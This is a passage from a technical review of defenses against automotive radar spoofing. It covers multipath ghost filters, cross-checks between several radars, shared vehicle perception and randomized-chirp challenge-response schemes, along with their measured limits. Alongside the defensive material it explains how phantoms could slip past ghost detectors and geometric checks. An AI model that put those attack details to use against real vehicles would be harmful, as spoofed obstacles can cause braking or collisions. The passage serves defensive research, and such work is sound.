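4. It works out which velocities the path could produce and checks whether the measured one is among them. This is a range of values, because the radar measures only part of the object's motion.

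The filter finds surfaces by grouping stationary radar detections and fitting lines to them. Errors in these lines double in the predicted mirror image, so a wall placed 0.5 m too far away shifts the image by 1 m, and a 1° error in the wall's direction rotates the image by 2°.

On 2,390 measurements taken mostly outside towns with a mass-produced sensor, the filter found 80% of clutter and took about 1 ms per measurement, not counting the search for surfaces. It also flagged 14% of detections from real moving objects. Of all the detections it flagged, 98.5% were clutter, partly because clutter made up 90% of all moving detections. With equal numbers of clutter and real detections, that share would be 85%.

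A radar with several transmitting and receiving antennas can recognize two-bounce ghosts without knowing where the wall is. It estimates the direction in which the signal left and the direction from which it returned. These are the same for a direct echo but differ for a two-bounce ghost. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Ghost Targets for Automotive Radar in the Presence of Multipath*, developed a statistical test for this difference. They ignore paths with more bounces because these are usually weak. A three-bounce mirror image would pass the test as a direct echo, since its signal leaves and returns via the same point on the wall.

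Kweon and Monga (2026), in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, estimate a grid $X$ of signal strengths for all pairs of return direction $g$ and departure direction $q$. Their method, TIGRE, adds a penalty to each cell:

$$\frac{|X_{g,q}|^2}{|X_{g,g}|^2+|X_{q,q}|^2+\epsilon_0}$$

The denominator is tiny if there is no real target in either direction, so the penalty suppresses ghosts that no target could have caused. In simulations with three targets and an SNR of 10 dB, the squared error of the grid was 1.57 with TIGRE and 5.62 with an earlier method. Each estimate took 1.2 s, too slow for a radar that produces a new frame every 20 to 100 ms. Both studies tested their methods only in simulation.

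All of these methods can prevent false attack alarms, but they don't identify phantoms. A ghost filter treats as real any detection it can't attribute to multipath from a nearby object, so it accepts a phantom on an empty road. The filter can even help an attacker. If a phantom appears at half a real car's distance and half its closing speed, the filter may discard the real car as the phantom's ghost.

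The rule for repeated bounces also conflicts with Intel's half-velocity flag. In the example with the car at 15 m, the flag would mark the real car, because its ghost is twice as fast. The later steps would probably clear the car, but only after the software had commanded a change of speed.

Deleting every detection that a reflection could explain may also remove the only sign of a hidden vehicle. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025) uses reflections in roadside tunnel radar to detect vehicles hidden behind others, and moves the ghost points back to the vehicles' true positions. Ding and colleagues built a tracker that estimates moving objects and reflecting walls together from the radar data. In 100 simulated runs with four objects, it produced 872 false positives, compared with 9,129 for a similar tracker without a multipath model. In another scenario, it kept following a car after a second one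 blocked the direct view. However, it processed 3.5 frames per second in the four-object simulation, while the radar supplied five. The test on real data used a single sequence with pedestrians and a cyclist. None of these tests included an attacker, who might place a phantom where the tracker would mistake it for the reflection of a hidden car.

### Expecting echoes that a phantom lacks

The opposite test treats a car beside a wall as suspicious if it produces no ghosts. This test can miss a phantom, because a spoofing signal can also bounce off the wall and create ghosts. The patent *Radar anti-spoofing system for identifying ghost objects created by reciprocity-based sensor spoofing* describes an attack in which the false signals reflect from real targets. The positions of the extra echoes are more useful for telling a phantom from a real car, because they depend on where the attacking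 device is.

The table uses the same wall as before, 7.5 m to the side. It compares a real car 10 m ahead with a phantom that also appears 10 m ahead but is created by a device at 20 m.

| Source | Extra detections from wall reflections |
|---|---|
| Real car at 10 m | 14.0 m at 0° and 56°; 18.0 m at 56° |
| Repeater at 20 m | 12.5 m at 0° and 37°; 15.0 m at 37° |
| Independent transmitter at 20 m | 12.5 m at 37° |

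Differences of 1.5 to 3 m and 19° are large enough to measure, but they disappear as the phantom approaches the device. An attacker with a narrow beam may also avoid illuminating the wall.

This test requires more information than explaining a detection as a ghost does. It depends on where the wall is, how far it extends, how well it reflects, and whether the weaker echo would pass the CFAR detector. *RISE* (2025), which uses ghosts to map rooms, notes that the visibility of ghosts depends on the scene and the signal processing.

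Recordings suggest that real objects often lack clear ghosts. In *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021), people and cyclists move beside reflective surfaces chosen to produce ghosts. The labels for these main objects include about 28,000 groups of at least three points from direct echoes, but only about 13,000 such groups from two- and three-bounce ghosts. Even if each ghost group matched a different direct echo, more than half of the direct echoes had no ghost of that size. These counts exclude reflections whose type the labellers couldn't determine. Cars reflect more strongly and might produce clear ghosts more often, but a test that rejected every object without a ghost would discard too many real ones.

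A multipath ghost in the expected place is useful evidence that an object is real. If such a ghost appears for 15% of real objects and 1% of phantoms, finding one multiplies the odds that the object is real by 15, while finding none multiplies them by only 0.86.

### Detectors trained on recorded ghosts

Neural networks can learn to recognize ghosts without being given the positions of walls. In *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar*, Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues (2020) trained PointNet++, a network that processes point clouds. They used about 100 recordings, made from a stationary car, of a single pedestrian or cyclist near reflecting surfaces, and labelled only three-bounce ghosts. When the network learned real objects and ghosts together, it found 56% of all ghost points, and 53% of the points it labelled as ghosts were correct. When it learned only ghosts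 and background, it found 73% of ghost points, but only 46% of its ghost labels were correct, and it mistook more than twice as many points on real objects for ghosts. Learning both together hardly affected its performance on real objects.

The Radar Ghost Dataset extended these recordings with labels for two-bounce ghosts and other reflections. It contains 111 sequences from 21 scenarios, totaling 71 minutes, with about 100,000 ghost points and 600,000 points from real objects. Each sequence has one main pedestrian or cyclist, so Kraus and colleagues also overlaid recordings to create scenes with several road users.

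Their baseline detectors looked for whole objects and ghosts instead of single points. With all ghosts in one class, average precision, which combines precision and recall, was about 55% for ghosts and 80% for real objects. Three-bounce ghosts were the hardest to detect, at 31–43%. In detectors trained without ghost labels, ghosts caused roughly 40–60% of false positives. The 2020 study reported only 8% for a similar network, but it counted individual points and only one type of ghost.

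In 2023, Kopp and colleagues criticized this dataset as a poor match for traffic, because the car never moves and there is usually only one moving object. They instead used RadarScenes, a public collection of real driving, and generated new labels automatically. They counted any detection as clutter if it moved at 0.5 m/s or more and didn't belong to a labelled moving object. They also retrained the 2020 network on this data for comparison.

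| Network | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 network, ghosts and real objects | Three-bounce ghosts, stationary car | 53% | 56% |
| 2020 network, ghosts only | Three-bounce ghosts, stationary car | 46% | 73% |
| 2020 network, retrained | All moving clutter, real driving | 57% | 82% |
| Best 2023 network | All moving clutter, real driving | 93% | 95% |

The last two rows are directly comparable and show a large improvement, but the first two measure a different task. The 2023 network also worked well on recordings from another car with its sensors arranged differently. After fine-tuning on that data, it clearly outperformed the rule-based filter from 2021, though it needed about 7 ms per point cloud on a GPU.

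*Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026) notes that existing methods have trouble suppressing multipath while keeping measurements of real objects. It looks for noise points by estimating point density over several frames. A density test would probably also keep a phantom that appears in every frame.

### Why a good ghost detector may miss attacks

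A recall of 95% means that the network finds 95% of natural clutter, but it doesn't measure what share of phantoms the network would find. A natural ghost depends on a real object and usually has a weaker echo, while an attacker can place a strong phantom in an empty lane. A network limited to the labels "real object", "ghost" and "background" may well label the phantom "real object", because that is what it imitates.

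The networks also depend heavily on Doppler velocity, which attackers can fake. When Kraus and colleagues removed it from the input in a 2021 study, the combined score for precision and recall fell from 95% to about 60% for real objects, and from 52–61% to below 5% for ghosts whose last bounce was off the wall. Unlike natural ghosts, phantoms can also be adapted to a filter, because an attacker can keep trying until one passes.

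A ghost test could still reject some phantom targets by accident. An independent transmitter may not reproduce the phase differences that show the direction in which the signal left the radar, so the test by Zheng and colleagues might reject its phantom as a two-bounce ghost. A repeater in direct view of the radar would preserve these phase differences, and its phantom would pass.

No published study appears to have tested the same detector on natural ghosts and on attacks. The closest is the drone-tracking benchmark by Le and Le, which includes "ghost" and "mirror" attacks. The ghost attack adds detections that belong to no aircraft, and the mirror attack reflects a true detection across a chosen axis. The mirror attack resembles a three-bounce ghost, but both attacks are simulated, and the benchmark doesn't compare them with real multipath.

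A direct test would need phantoms from a real spoofing device, recorded in traffic near reflecting walls, with separate labels for real objects, ghosts and phantoms. It would have to measure how many phantoms the detector accepts as real and how many natural ghosts set off the attack alarm.

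## Agreement between several radars

The checks so far compare measurements from a single radar, and a careful attacker can make all those measurements agree. A second radar makes deception harder because a real object has one position, whichever radar detects it. For a phantom, each radar combines a false distance with the true direction of the attacking device. That direction differs between two separated radars, so they place the phantom in different positions.

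### Two lines of sight to one emitter

Suppose two radars on a car's front bumper are a distance $b$ apart. An emitter at distance $R_s$, midway between them, makes both report an object at distance $R_g$. The left radar sits at $-b/2$, and its line to the emitter moves $b/2$ to the right over the distance $R_s$. If the line continues to $R_g$, it ends at

$$x_L = -\frac{b}{2}+\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{R_g}{R_s} = \frac{b}{2}\left(\frac{R_g}{R_s}-1\right)$$

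The right radar's result is the mirror image, $x_R=-x_L$, so the two positions differ sideways by

$$\Delta x = b\left|\frac{R_g}{R_s}-1\right|$$

With $b = 1.5$ m, $R_s = 20$ m and $R_g = 50$ m, the disagreement is $1.5\times1.5 = 2.25$ m. The left radar places the phantom about 1.1 m to the right of centre, and the right radar places it about 1.1 m to the left. For a real point-like object, the two positions would differ only by measurement error.

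Errors in a radar's reported position come mainly from the bearing. By a standard approximation, the bearing error of an isolated echo is the angular resolution divided by $1.6\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{SNR}}$. A small radar with a resolution of 9.5° has an error of about 0.4° at an SNR of 20 dB and 1.3° at 10 dB. At range $R_g$, a bearing error of $\sigma_\theta$ radians moves the reported position sideways by $R_g\sigma_\theta$. If two radars have independent errors of this size, a three-sigma gate for comparing their positions is $3\sqrt2\,R_g\sigma_\theta$.

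| Bearing error of each radar | Gate at 50 m | Chance of catching the 2.25 m disagreement in one frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° | 0.37 m | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5° | 1.85 m | 74% |
| 1° | 3.70 m | 12% |

Averaging ten frames would reduce a 1° error to about 0.3° if the errors were independent. It would not remove a mounting error, though. A radar that points 1° off its assumed direction misplaces every object at 50 m by 0.87 m.

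### Where the radars agree on a phantom

The formula gives zero when $R_g = R_s$, because both lines of sight meet at the emitter. Dividing the disagreement by $R_g$ turns it into an angle, and a phantom passes the three-sigma gate if

$$b\left|\frac{1}{R_s}-\frac{1}{R_g}\right| \le 3\sqrt2\,\sigma_\theta$$

The range of distances that pass can be very large:

| Baseline | Bearing error | Distance of the emitter | Phantoms that pass |
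|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.1° | 20 m | From 18 to 22 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.5° | 20 m | From 13 to 40 m |
| 1.5 m | 1° | 20 m | Everything beyond 10 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.5° | 20 m | Everything beyond 8 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.5° | 50 m | Everything beyond 22 m |

The test works best for phantoms much closer than the emitter. For an emitter at 35 m and a phantom at 10 m, the angle is 6.1°, well outside the 2.1° gate needed for a bearing error of 0.5°. However, if the phantom starts at the emitter's position and then approaches, the test may detect it too late.

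Komissarov's simulated emergency stop is such a case. The emitter is in a car that stays 60 m ahead of the victim, while the phantom brakes at 10 m/s² and appears to reach the victim after about 3.5 seconds. With a 1.5 m baseline and a bearing error of 0.5°, the disagreement between the radars reaches the gate only after 2.7 seconds, when the phantom appears 24 m away. The victim has probably braked by then. With an error of 0.1°, the disagreement would reach the gate after 1.7 seconds, at 46 m.

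Real cars also cause disagreements. One radar may receive its strongest echo from the left rear corner of a car and the other from the right, which can put their detections 1.8 m apart. A phantom at 10 m created from 35 m away causes a disagreement of only 1.07 m. A check that compares single points would therefore have to accept the phantom or reject some real cars. Comparing the outlines of whole clusters would help if the radars detect enough points.

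The comparison is impossible when only one radar has a clear view, for example of a pedestrian at the edge of a parked van, but the car still needs a rule for such cases. If it brakes for anything that either radar reports, an attacker only has to deceive one. If it requires both radars to agree, it discards real objects that only one radar saw, and an attacker can hide a car by jamming one radar. The rule determines whether a false measurement survives the step that combines the sensors' data, and Zhang and colleagues stress in their survey of sensor attacks that a false measurement causes harm only if it does.

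*Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar* (Kapoor, Vora and Kang, 2018) extends beamforming in a MIMO radar to detect attacks. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, its method outperformed three others in detection and ranging accuracy. But the beams all come from the same unit, so they provide almost no baseline for triangulation and cannot replace physically separate radars.

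### Fitting radial velocities to one motion

For an object with sideways velocity $v_x$ and forward velocity $v_y$, radar $i$ measures the part along its own line of sight:

$$v_i = v_x\sin\theta_i + v_y\cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the bearing. Two radars give two equations, which software can solve for the full velocity in a single frame. Additional measurements allow a check, because one motion has to fit them all.

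Lopez Fernandez, Samarasekera and colleagues (2025), in *Velocity vector estimation in automotive radar networks*, tested this with two modules 1.01 m apart, operating from 76.5 GHz upwards. Besides each module's own echoes, they used signals that one module sent and the other received. Their software works in four steps:

1. It finds detections separately in each of the four sets of signals.
2. It converts the detections to positions in a common coordinate system.
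3. It groups detections that lie close together and discards isolated ones.
4. It finds the velocity that best fits the radial velocities in each group.

The third step already tests for agreement. In one example with two real targets 8 m away, it kept both and discarded three ghosts. The test ignores velocity because a real object should have a slightly different radial velocity for each module.

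The system measured the speed of a metal pole moving at 1 m/s with a typical error of 0.032 m/s. But the pole moved at right angles to the line between the modules, so most of its motion was in the direction a single radar already measures well. For a pedestrian 10 to 12 m away, the velocity estimates closely matched a lidar's. Lopez Fernandez and colleagues report acceptable results up to 25 m for a car 1.5 m wide, but they did not test attacks.

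The limited distance follows from the geometry. For an object straight ahead at distance $R$, the radial velocities measured by two radars a distance $b$ apart differ by only about $v_xb/R$, where $v_x$ is the object's sideways velocity. If each Doppler velocity has an error of $\sigma_D$, the error of the sideways velocity is therefore $\sqrt2\,\sigma_DR/b$. With a Doppler error of 0.1 m/s and a 1.5 m baseline, the sideways velocity error is 0.9 m/s at 10 m and 2.4 m/s at 25 m.

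The method is a much weaker test for phantoms than comparing positions, because two equations with two unknowns have a solution for almost any pair of measured velocities. Suppose a device 20 m ahead, with no motion relative to the car, makes both radars measure a closing speed of 10 m/s. The solution is an ordinary object moving straight towards the car. A third radar halfway between the two radars would measure 10.007 m/s if the object were real and 10 m/s if the device produced the signal, but no automotive radar could detect a difference of 7 mm/s.

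The test is useful when the viewing angles are wider. If two radars observe the device from directions 60° apart and a third observes it from halfway between, the same attack leaves a disagreement of about 1.5 m/s. Radars along a road can have such viewing angles, but radars on one bumper have them only for objects very close to the car.

An extended object provides more equations than a single point. *Instantaneous full-motion estimation of arbitrary objects using dual Doppler radar* uses two radars to find an object's forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate from a single measurement. Velocities chosen separately for each point of a phantom would probably not fit any rigid motion, but a phantom whose points all approach at the same speed along one line would.

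### Results from larger radar networks

Military radar networks use much longer baselines than cars do. An emitter that adds the same distance $D$ to two radars' measurements creates phantoms that are $2D\sin(\alpha/2)$ apart, where $\alpha$ is the angle at the emitter between the lines of sight to the two radars. In the car example, $\alpha$ is only 4.3°.

*Range Deception Jamming Performance Evaluation for Moving Targets* (2023) simulates one airborne emitter against networks of two, three and four ground radars. Software converts the radars' tracks to common coordinates and accepts a pair of points as one object if they differ by no more than three standard deviations in each direction. With two radars 22 km apart, the simulation gave these results:

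| Distance added by the emitter | Share of track points accepted as one object |
|---|---|
| None (real target) | 90.2% |
| 10 km | 82.6% |
| 20 km | 72.3% |
| 30 km | 60.0% |
| 40 km | 25.4% |

Radars were harder to deceive when they were farther apart. If an attack counts as successful when at least 80% of points agree, the emitter could add 35–40 km against radars 11 km apart, 5–10 km against radars 45 km apart, and less than 0.5 km against radars 89 km apart. Networks of three and four radars were harder to deceive than pairs.

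The percentages are a poor guide to what such a check can achieve. The coordinates put the two phantoms roughly 2.7 km apart when the emitter added 10 km, so the gate must have been kilometres wide. The gate also rejected almost 10% of points from the real target, although three-sigma limits in three directions should reject only about 1%. A better estimate of the measurement errors might allow a narrower gate, but that could also reject more real points.

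Radar networks can also compare the signals themselves. Echoes from a real target are largely uncorrelated between widely separated receivers, while false signals from one emitter are highly correlated, according to a 2025 survey by Calatrava and colleagues. A real aircraft has many reflecting points whose echoes combine differently in each direction, but an emitter sends every receiver the same signal.

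*Cooperative Anti-Deception Jamming in a Distributed Multiple-Radar System under Registration Errors* (2022) uses this difference even when the radars' positions are known only approximately. Its two transmitters and five receivers form ten channels, so each detection $i$ has a list $x_i$ of ten complex signal values. The method takes the strongest signal near the expected position in each channel and compares every pair of detections:

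$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{|x_i^Hx_j|}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

Two detections count as a match if $\rho_{ij}$ is at least 0.5. The method rejects any detection with more than two matches.

The simulation had four aircraft, two of which each created eight phantoms. In 100,000 runs per setting, the method kept more than 95% of real aircraft and accepted fewer than 0.9% of phantoms. An earlier method accepted more than 70% of phantoms when there were position errors.

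These are the best detection figures for any radar network discussed here, but the rule works only if the attacker sends many phantoms. With three phantoms from one emitter, each has only two matches, so all three pass, and an attacker needs only one to make a car brake. The simulation also leaves out multipath and occlusion, which could make false signals less correlated and so harder to recognize.

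A car could use a simpler version of this test. Another car's echo should flicker differently in two radars 1.5 m apart. An echo that always brightens and fades equally in both would be suspicious, but a metal post could also produce one.

### Several emitters or separately aimed beams

A radar measures the direction a signal comes from, so an attacker usually has to be in a car's lane to make a phantom appear there (*Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, 2024). Vennam and colleagues acknowledge that their own repeater has this limitation.

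An attacker who aims a separate beam at each of two radars can give them different false distances and velocities, but both radars still measure the direction of the same device. Their lines of sight meet only at the device, so no choice of false distances can make the measured positions agree anywhere else.

An attacker with several emitters would need one on each radar's line to the phantom. At the attacker's distance, those lines are $b(1-R_s/R_g)$ apart, or 0.9 m in the worked example. Each signal would also have to reach only the intended radar. Radars 1.5 m apart are separated by just 4.3° when seen from 20 m away, and by 1.7° from 50 m. If both signals reached both radars at the same apparent distance and velocity, a small radar could not separate them, and the bearing it measured would depend on how they combined.

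If the emitters' spacing is fixed, the positions agree only while the phantom stays 2.5 times as far away as the emitters, so it must approach 2.5 times as fast as they do. An attacker who wants a different motion has to continuously change the spacing or the apparent directions.

Some attacks falsify direction. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* outlines an attack that uses controlled distances to place phantoms at an angle to the transmitting antenna. Calatrava and colleagues describe cross-eye jamming, in which two coordinated sources of equal strength and opposite phase distort the arriving wave so that the radar measures a false direction. To fool several radars, the attacker would have to make each one measure a direction consistent with the same false position.

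Spoofing several radars at once is harder when they face different ways. In tests for *Who is in Control?*, spoofing was reliable within about 10° of the victim radar's central direction and failed outside it. An attacker therefore has to be in the field of view of every radar that should report the phantom. But radars that face different ways also detect fewer of the same real objects.

Calatrava and colleagues report that, in military research, coordinated attackers can infer a network's layout and create matching false targets for several radars at once. One proposed response is to add passive radars, which receive signals without transmitting. This makes them harder to locate, so the attacker is less likely to know what direction and distance each one should measure for a false target.

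### Radars on different frequency bands

If a car has radars in two frequency bands, an attacker must deceive both types of hardware. A repeater built for 24 GHz cannot be expected to return a 77 GHz signal, so a phantom object might appear in only one band. Several radars of the same type offer less protection. *BlueFMCW* assumes that every car of a given model has the same radar, which lets an attacker study one car and apply the results to others.

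Using different chirp settings within one band provides some of the same protection against independent transmitters, because the attacker has to estimate each radar's settings. It does not protect against a repeater with enough bandwidth.

A second band can also improve the comparison of Doppler velocity with range rate. With the same chirp period, a 24 GHz radar measures velocities unambiguously up to 40 m/s, compared with 12.5 m/s for the 77 GHz example radar. The lower band can therefore show which of the possible velocities at 77 GHz is correct. However, for antennas of the same width, the 24 GHz radar's angular resolution is about 3.2 times as coarse, which weakens the comparison of positions.

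Using two bands doesn't make the phantom's position any harder to fake if both radars are at the same place on the car. An attacker can mount a device for each band side by side, and both radars will then report the phantom at the same position. If the radars were on opposite sides of the bumper, the attacker would have to spoof both bands and also make the phantom's position match from two viewpoints. None of the automotive studies discussed here measured how often such a pair detects an attack or rejects a real object.

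### Other vehicles and roadside radars

A roadside radar can view an emitter from a direction that the car's own radars cannot. Suppose its line of sight crosses the car's at a right angle, and a repeater adds 30 m to both measurements. The two phantoms are then 42 m apart, compared with 2.25 m for two radars on the bumper, so position errors of a metre or two between the car and the roadside unit would hardly matter. If the emitter deceives only the car, the roadside radar may show nothing at the phantom's position.

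*Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a defense of this kind for lidar, in which nearby vehicles share scans to find discrepancies caused by spoofing. But each car then has to trust data from the others. One of them could report an obstacle that doesn't exist, or report an empty road so that another car rejects its own correct detection.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested attacks by someone who controls one vehicle in a group that shares lidar data. In simulation, more than 86% of attempts to add or remove an object at a chosen position succeeded. In tests with three real vehicles, the attacks caused collisions and hard braking. Encryption and signed messages don't prevent these attacks, because the attacker changes the data before the vehicle signs and sends it.

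In this countermeasure, each vehicle shares a map that labels the ground as free, occupied or unknown. Software first looks for places marked free on one vehicle's map and occupied on another's. It then merges the maps and checks them against the detected objects. An object should not stand on free ground, and every moving occupied area on the road should match an object. The method detected 91.5% of attacks, with a false positive rate below 3%. It requires at least one honest vehicle to see the affected area.

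This check would be harder with radar, since an area without detections may still contain a faint object. Labeling such areas free may contradict another vehicle's correct detection of a pedestrian, but labeling them unknown means the radar can't contradict a phantom there. Zhang and colleagues also exclude attacks on the sensors themselves, so their figures don't cover a spoofed radar and a partner vehicle that sends false data at the same time.

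A vehicle with only one partner can't tell from a disagreement whose data are false. Three independent observers can outvote one attacker only if all three can see the place in question, and an attacker who poses as several vehicles can still win the vote. According to *Consensus-based distributed target tracking with false data injection attacks over radar network*, an anomaly in one part of a radar network can spread quickly and make tracking fail. If vehicles shared their original measurements along with finished tracks, each could repeat the geometric test before accepting a partner's conclusion, although a partner that knows the geometry can invent measurements that pass.

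## Tests that vary the radar's signal

The checks described so far only examine the signals a radar receives, but a radar can also vary the signal it transmits. In a method called challenge-response, the radar changes its signal at random and tests whether the received signals change as real echoes would. Intel's proposal to change the car's speed is also a challenge, but a radar can change its chirps within microseconds and without the car braking.

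An independent transmitter can't predict random changes, but a repeater returns them with the rest of the signal. To fake a distance, however, a repeater has to delay the signal, as a longer path would, or shift its frequency. An FMCW radar calculates distance and velocity from frequencies, so it reads an artificial shift $f_m$ as both an extra distance and an extra velocity:

$$\Delta d = \frac{c\,f_m}{2S}, \qquad \Delta v = \frac{\lambda f_m}{2}$$

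where $S$ is the slope of the chirp. The challenges that work against repeaters detect this artificial shift, and a repeater that truly delays the signal doesn't need one.

### Silent intervals

The simplest challenge is for the radar to stop transmitting at a random moment and listen. An object that only reflects sends nothing back while the radar is silent, so any remaining signal must come from an attacker. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) developed this idea into a general scheme called PyCRA in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*.

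An attacker who knows the scheme will try to stop as soon as the sensor does. Shoukry and colleagues argue that this always takes some time, because no hardware can switch off instantly. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 ms to fade and the sensor's own took 35 ms, so the software predicted the decay of the sensor's signal, subtracted it and found the attacker's signal in the remainder. They also propose weakening the sensor's signal before a silence, so that the attacker needs longer to notice the change.

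PyCRA reports tests on RFID readers and on magnetic sensors of the kind that measure wheel speed, but only argues that its method would work for radar. The argument holds for an independent transmitter that keeps sending after the radar stops. It is much weaker for a repeater, because real radar echoes also arrive late. The echo of a car 150 m away keeps arriving for 1 µs after the radar stops. If a repeater's electronics take 50 ns, its signal stops when the echo of an object 7.5 m behind it would, so the timing looks normal.

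Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, completely bypassed PyCRA's detection on a medical drop counter, a simpler sensor than a radar, using a cheap microcontroller and a few basic components. They did not test a radar. Toker and Alsweiss (2020), in *Design of a Cyberattack Resilient 77 GHz Automotive Radar Sensor*, point out that better detection requires shorter transmissions, which means less data because the sensor collects no measurements when it is off.

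### Random phases and start frequencies

A radar can avoid these gaps by changing its chirps instead of switching them off. In *Who is in Control?*, Sun and colleagues give each chirp a random starting phase. A real echo carries the same phase, which cancels when the radar mixes the echo with the outgoing signal. If another transmitter doesn't know the phase, its signal still has a random phase in each chirp after mixing, and the radar can't combine it into a peak. The total amplitude of $N$ chirps is $N$ times that of one chirp when they add up in step, but typically only $\sqrt N$ times when their phases are random. With 256 chirps, this reduces the power of the phantom's peak by a factor of 256, or 24 dB.

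The phantom's lost energy spreads over all the velocity cells at its distance. A phantom that would have stood 30 dB above the noise leaves energy about 6 dB above the noise in each cell, which may be enough to hide a pedestrian at the same distance. The defense can therefore turn a phantom attack into a weak removal attack.

A radar can start each chirp at a new random frequency, which scatters the attacker's phantom over many distances or pushes it outside the receiver's frequency range. If the chirps rise by 12.8 MHz per microsecond, an error of 1 MHz in the attacker's start frequency moves the phantom by 11.7 m.

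Sun and colleagues tested both versions on a 60 GHz radar against their own transmitter. With random phases, the false obstacle became a smear without a distinct peak, and with random start frequencies, the attack had no meaningful effect. They report no detection or false rejection rates. The attack was also easy to stop because it worked only if the radar repeated its signal. Their equipment needed 1 to 3 µs to recognize the signal, a delay that would have placed a phantom at least 150 m behind the transmitter, so it replied several frames later.

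Qian and Pathak (2025), in *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, consider repeaters immune to both kinds of change.

Engineers also study random chirps to reduce interference between ordinary radars. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (2026) models chirps that start at random times, and *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) examines changing the start frequency with every chirp. A radar whose chirps already fill the available band, such as one that uses all 4 GHz between 77 and 81 GHz for fine distance resolution, cannot vary its start frequency, but it can still vary its phase and timing.

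### Changing the slope

A change of slope also moves the phantoms created by repeaters that shift the frequency. Suppose such a device is 20 m away and shifts the signal by 2.56 MHz. At a slope of 12.8 MHz per microsecond, the shift adds 30 m to the measured distance, so the phantom appears at 50 m. At 16 MHz per microsecond, the same shift adds 24 m and the phantom appears at 44 m. A real object appears at the same distance at both slopes, because the radar accounts for the slope when it calculates distance.

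*A Frequency-Domain Spoofing Attack on FMCW Radars and Its Mitigation Technique* proposes a hybrid-chirp waveform based on this effect. An attacker could respond by measuring each slope and adjusting the shift. According to Qian and Pathak, a repeater that estimates the chirp's settings in real time works even when the slopes are random.

Toker and Alsweiss keep the steepness of the chirps constant and randomly choose whether each one rises or falls. If an attacker's chirp falls while the radar's rises, the signal appears at a negative distance, where no real object can be. Half of the 128 chirps in a frame rise, which allows more than $10^{37}$ different sequences. The software measures the average power at negative distances in every chirp and raises an alarm if the highest value exceeds twice the noise power, so one wrongly guessed slope can expose the attacker.

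The researchers tested this with 77 GHz recordings and found no false alarms in 1,000 frames of a car driving in front of the radar. That alone shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, or one false alarm every 13 seconds at 25 frames per second. The rate for receiver noise alone should be far lower, because each value averages over 128 frequency cells. The researchers fitted a bell curve to the results and estimated this rate at well below one in a million.

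Other radars are more likely to cause false alarms. One of the test attacks was the signal of a second, unsynchronized radar from the same product family, so a car with such a radar could trigger the alarm even when no one is attacking.

The detector found all five types of attack once their power was comparable to the noise. Three example maps suggest that attacks slightly weaker than this did little harm, since an approaching vehicle stayed clearly visible. However, Toker and Alsweiss recorded the attack signals separately and added them to the radar data in software. They also assume that the attacker can't identify a chirp's slope within the 60 µs it lasts.

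If a repeater shifts the frequency, the distance it adds changes sign with the chirp's slope. A repeater at 20 m that creates a phantom at 50 m on rising chirps would put it at −10 m on falling ones, and the detector should find it because that distance is negative. The detector could miss a repeater at 35 m whose phantom appears at 10 m on rising chirps and 60 m on falling ones, because both distances are positive. The software would have to compare the two sets of chirps to notice the jump. The experiments did not include a repeater.

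### How SCR exposes artificial frequency shifts

When the slope varies between chirps, the radar can't combine them as precisely as identical ones. Qian and Pathak's system, SCR, keeps every chirp the same and varies only the pauses between them. It tests separately for small frequency shifts, which imitate velocity, and large ones, which imitate distance.

**Splitting each chirp** exposes false velocities. A true Doppler shift grows in proportion to the transmitted frequency, while an artificial shift is the same at every frequency. SCR splits a 4 GHz chirp into a lower half centred on 78 GHz and an upper half centred on 80 GHz, and calculates a velocity spectrum from each. For an object moving at 1 m/s, the true Doppler shift is about 527 Hz and differs by 13 Hz between the two halves. That difference is smaller than the 19.5 Hz resolution of a frame with 512 chirps, so the software calculates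 the spectrum in steps of 1 Hz. The finer steps locate a single peak more precisely, though they can't separate two overlapping peaks.

The software then rescales the frequencies of the lower half by 80/78, which lines up the peaks of real objects. A device that adds 1 kHz produces peaks about 25 Hz apart, because its shift was equal in both halves before the rescaling. If the device also moves, the Doppler shift from its real motion lines up too, so the gap between the peaks comes only from the artificial shift.

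This is another way to compare Doppler velocity with range rate. The phase difference between the two halves depends on the object's distance, so its rate of change gives a range rate within a single 51 ms frame.

**Splitting each frame** into regular and irregular chirps exposes false distances. A frequency shift large enough to add distance also turns the signal's phase many times between one chirp and the next. If the chirps are evenly spaced, the attacker can choose a shift that makes a whole number of turns, or slightly more, to produce any velocity. SCR therefore sends half of the chirps at regular intervals and randomly varies the pauses between the rest by up to 20 µs. In 20 µs, a shift of 200 kHz turns the phase four times, so the phases at the irregular chirps are effectively random and the phantom's peak disappears. An object moving at 5 m/s turns the phase by only a twentieth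 of a turn in that time, and the software can correct for this using each chirp's start time.

SCR compares the height $P$ of a peak in the two groups:

$$D = \frac{P_{regular}-P_{irregular}}{P_{regular}}$$

The result is close to 0 for a real object and close to 1 for a phantom. The regular chirps are needed because the phantom would otherwise disappear into the noise without any warning.

### Field tests at 77 GHz

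Qian and Pathak tested SCR with a commercial 77 GHz radar in a laboratory and a car park. Their attacking device, a horn antenna with an electronic switch, reflected the radar's signal with a chosen frequency shift.

| | Velocity test (split chirps) | Distance test (split frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Gap between the two peaks | Relative loss of peak height |
| Threshold | 5 Hz | 0.5 |
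| Range of artificial shifts | 0.5–11 kHz (0.95–20.9 m/s) | 20 kHz–1 MHz (0.05–2.3 m) |
| Number of chirps needed | More than 128 | 64 |
| Processing time per frame | 545.7 ms | 56.8 ms |

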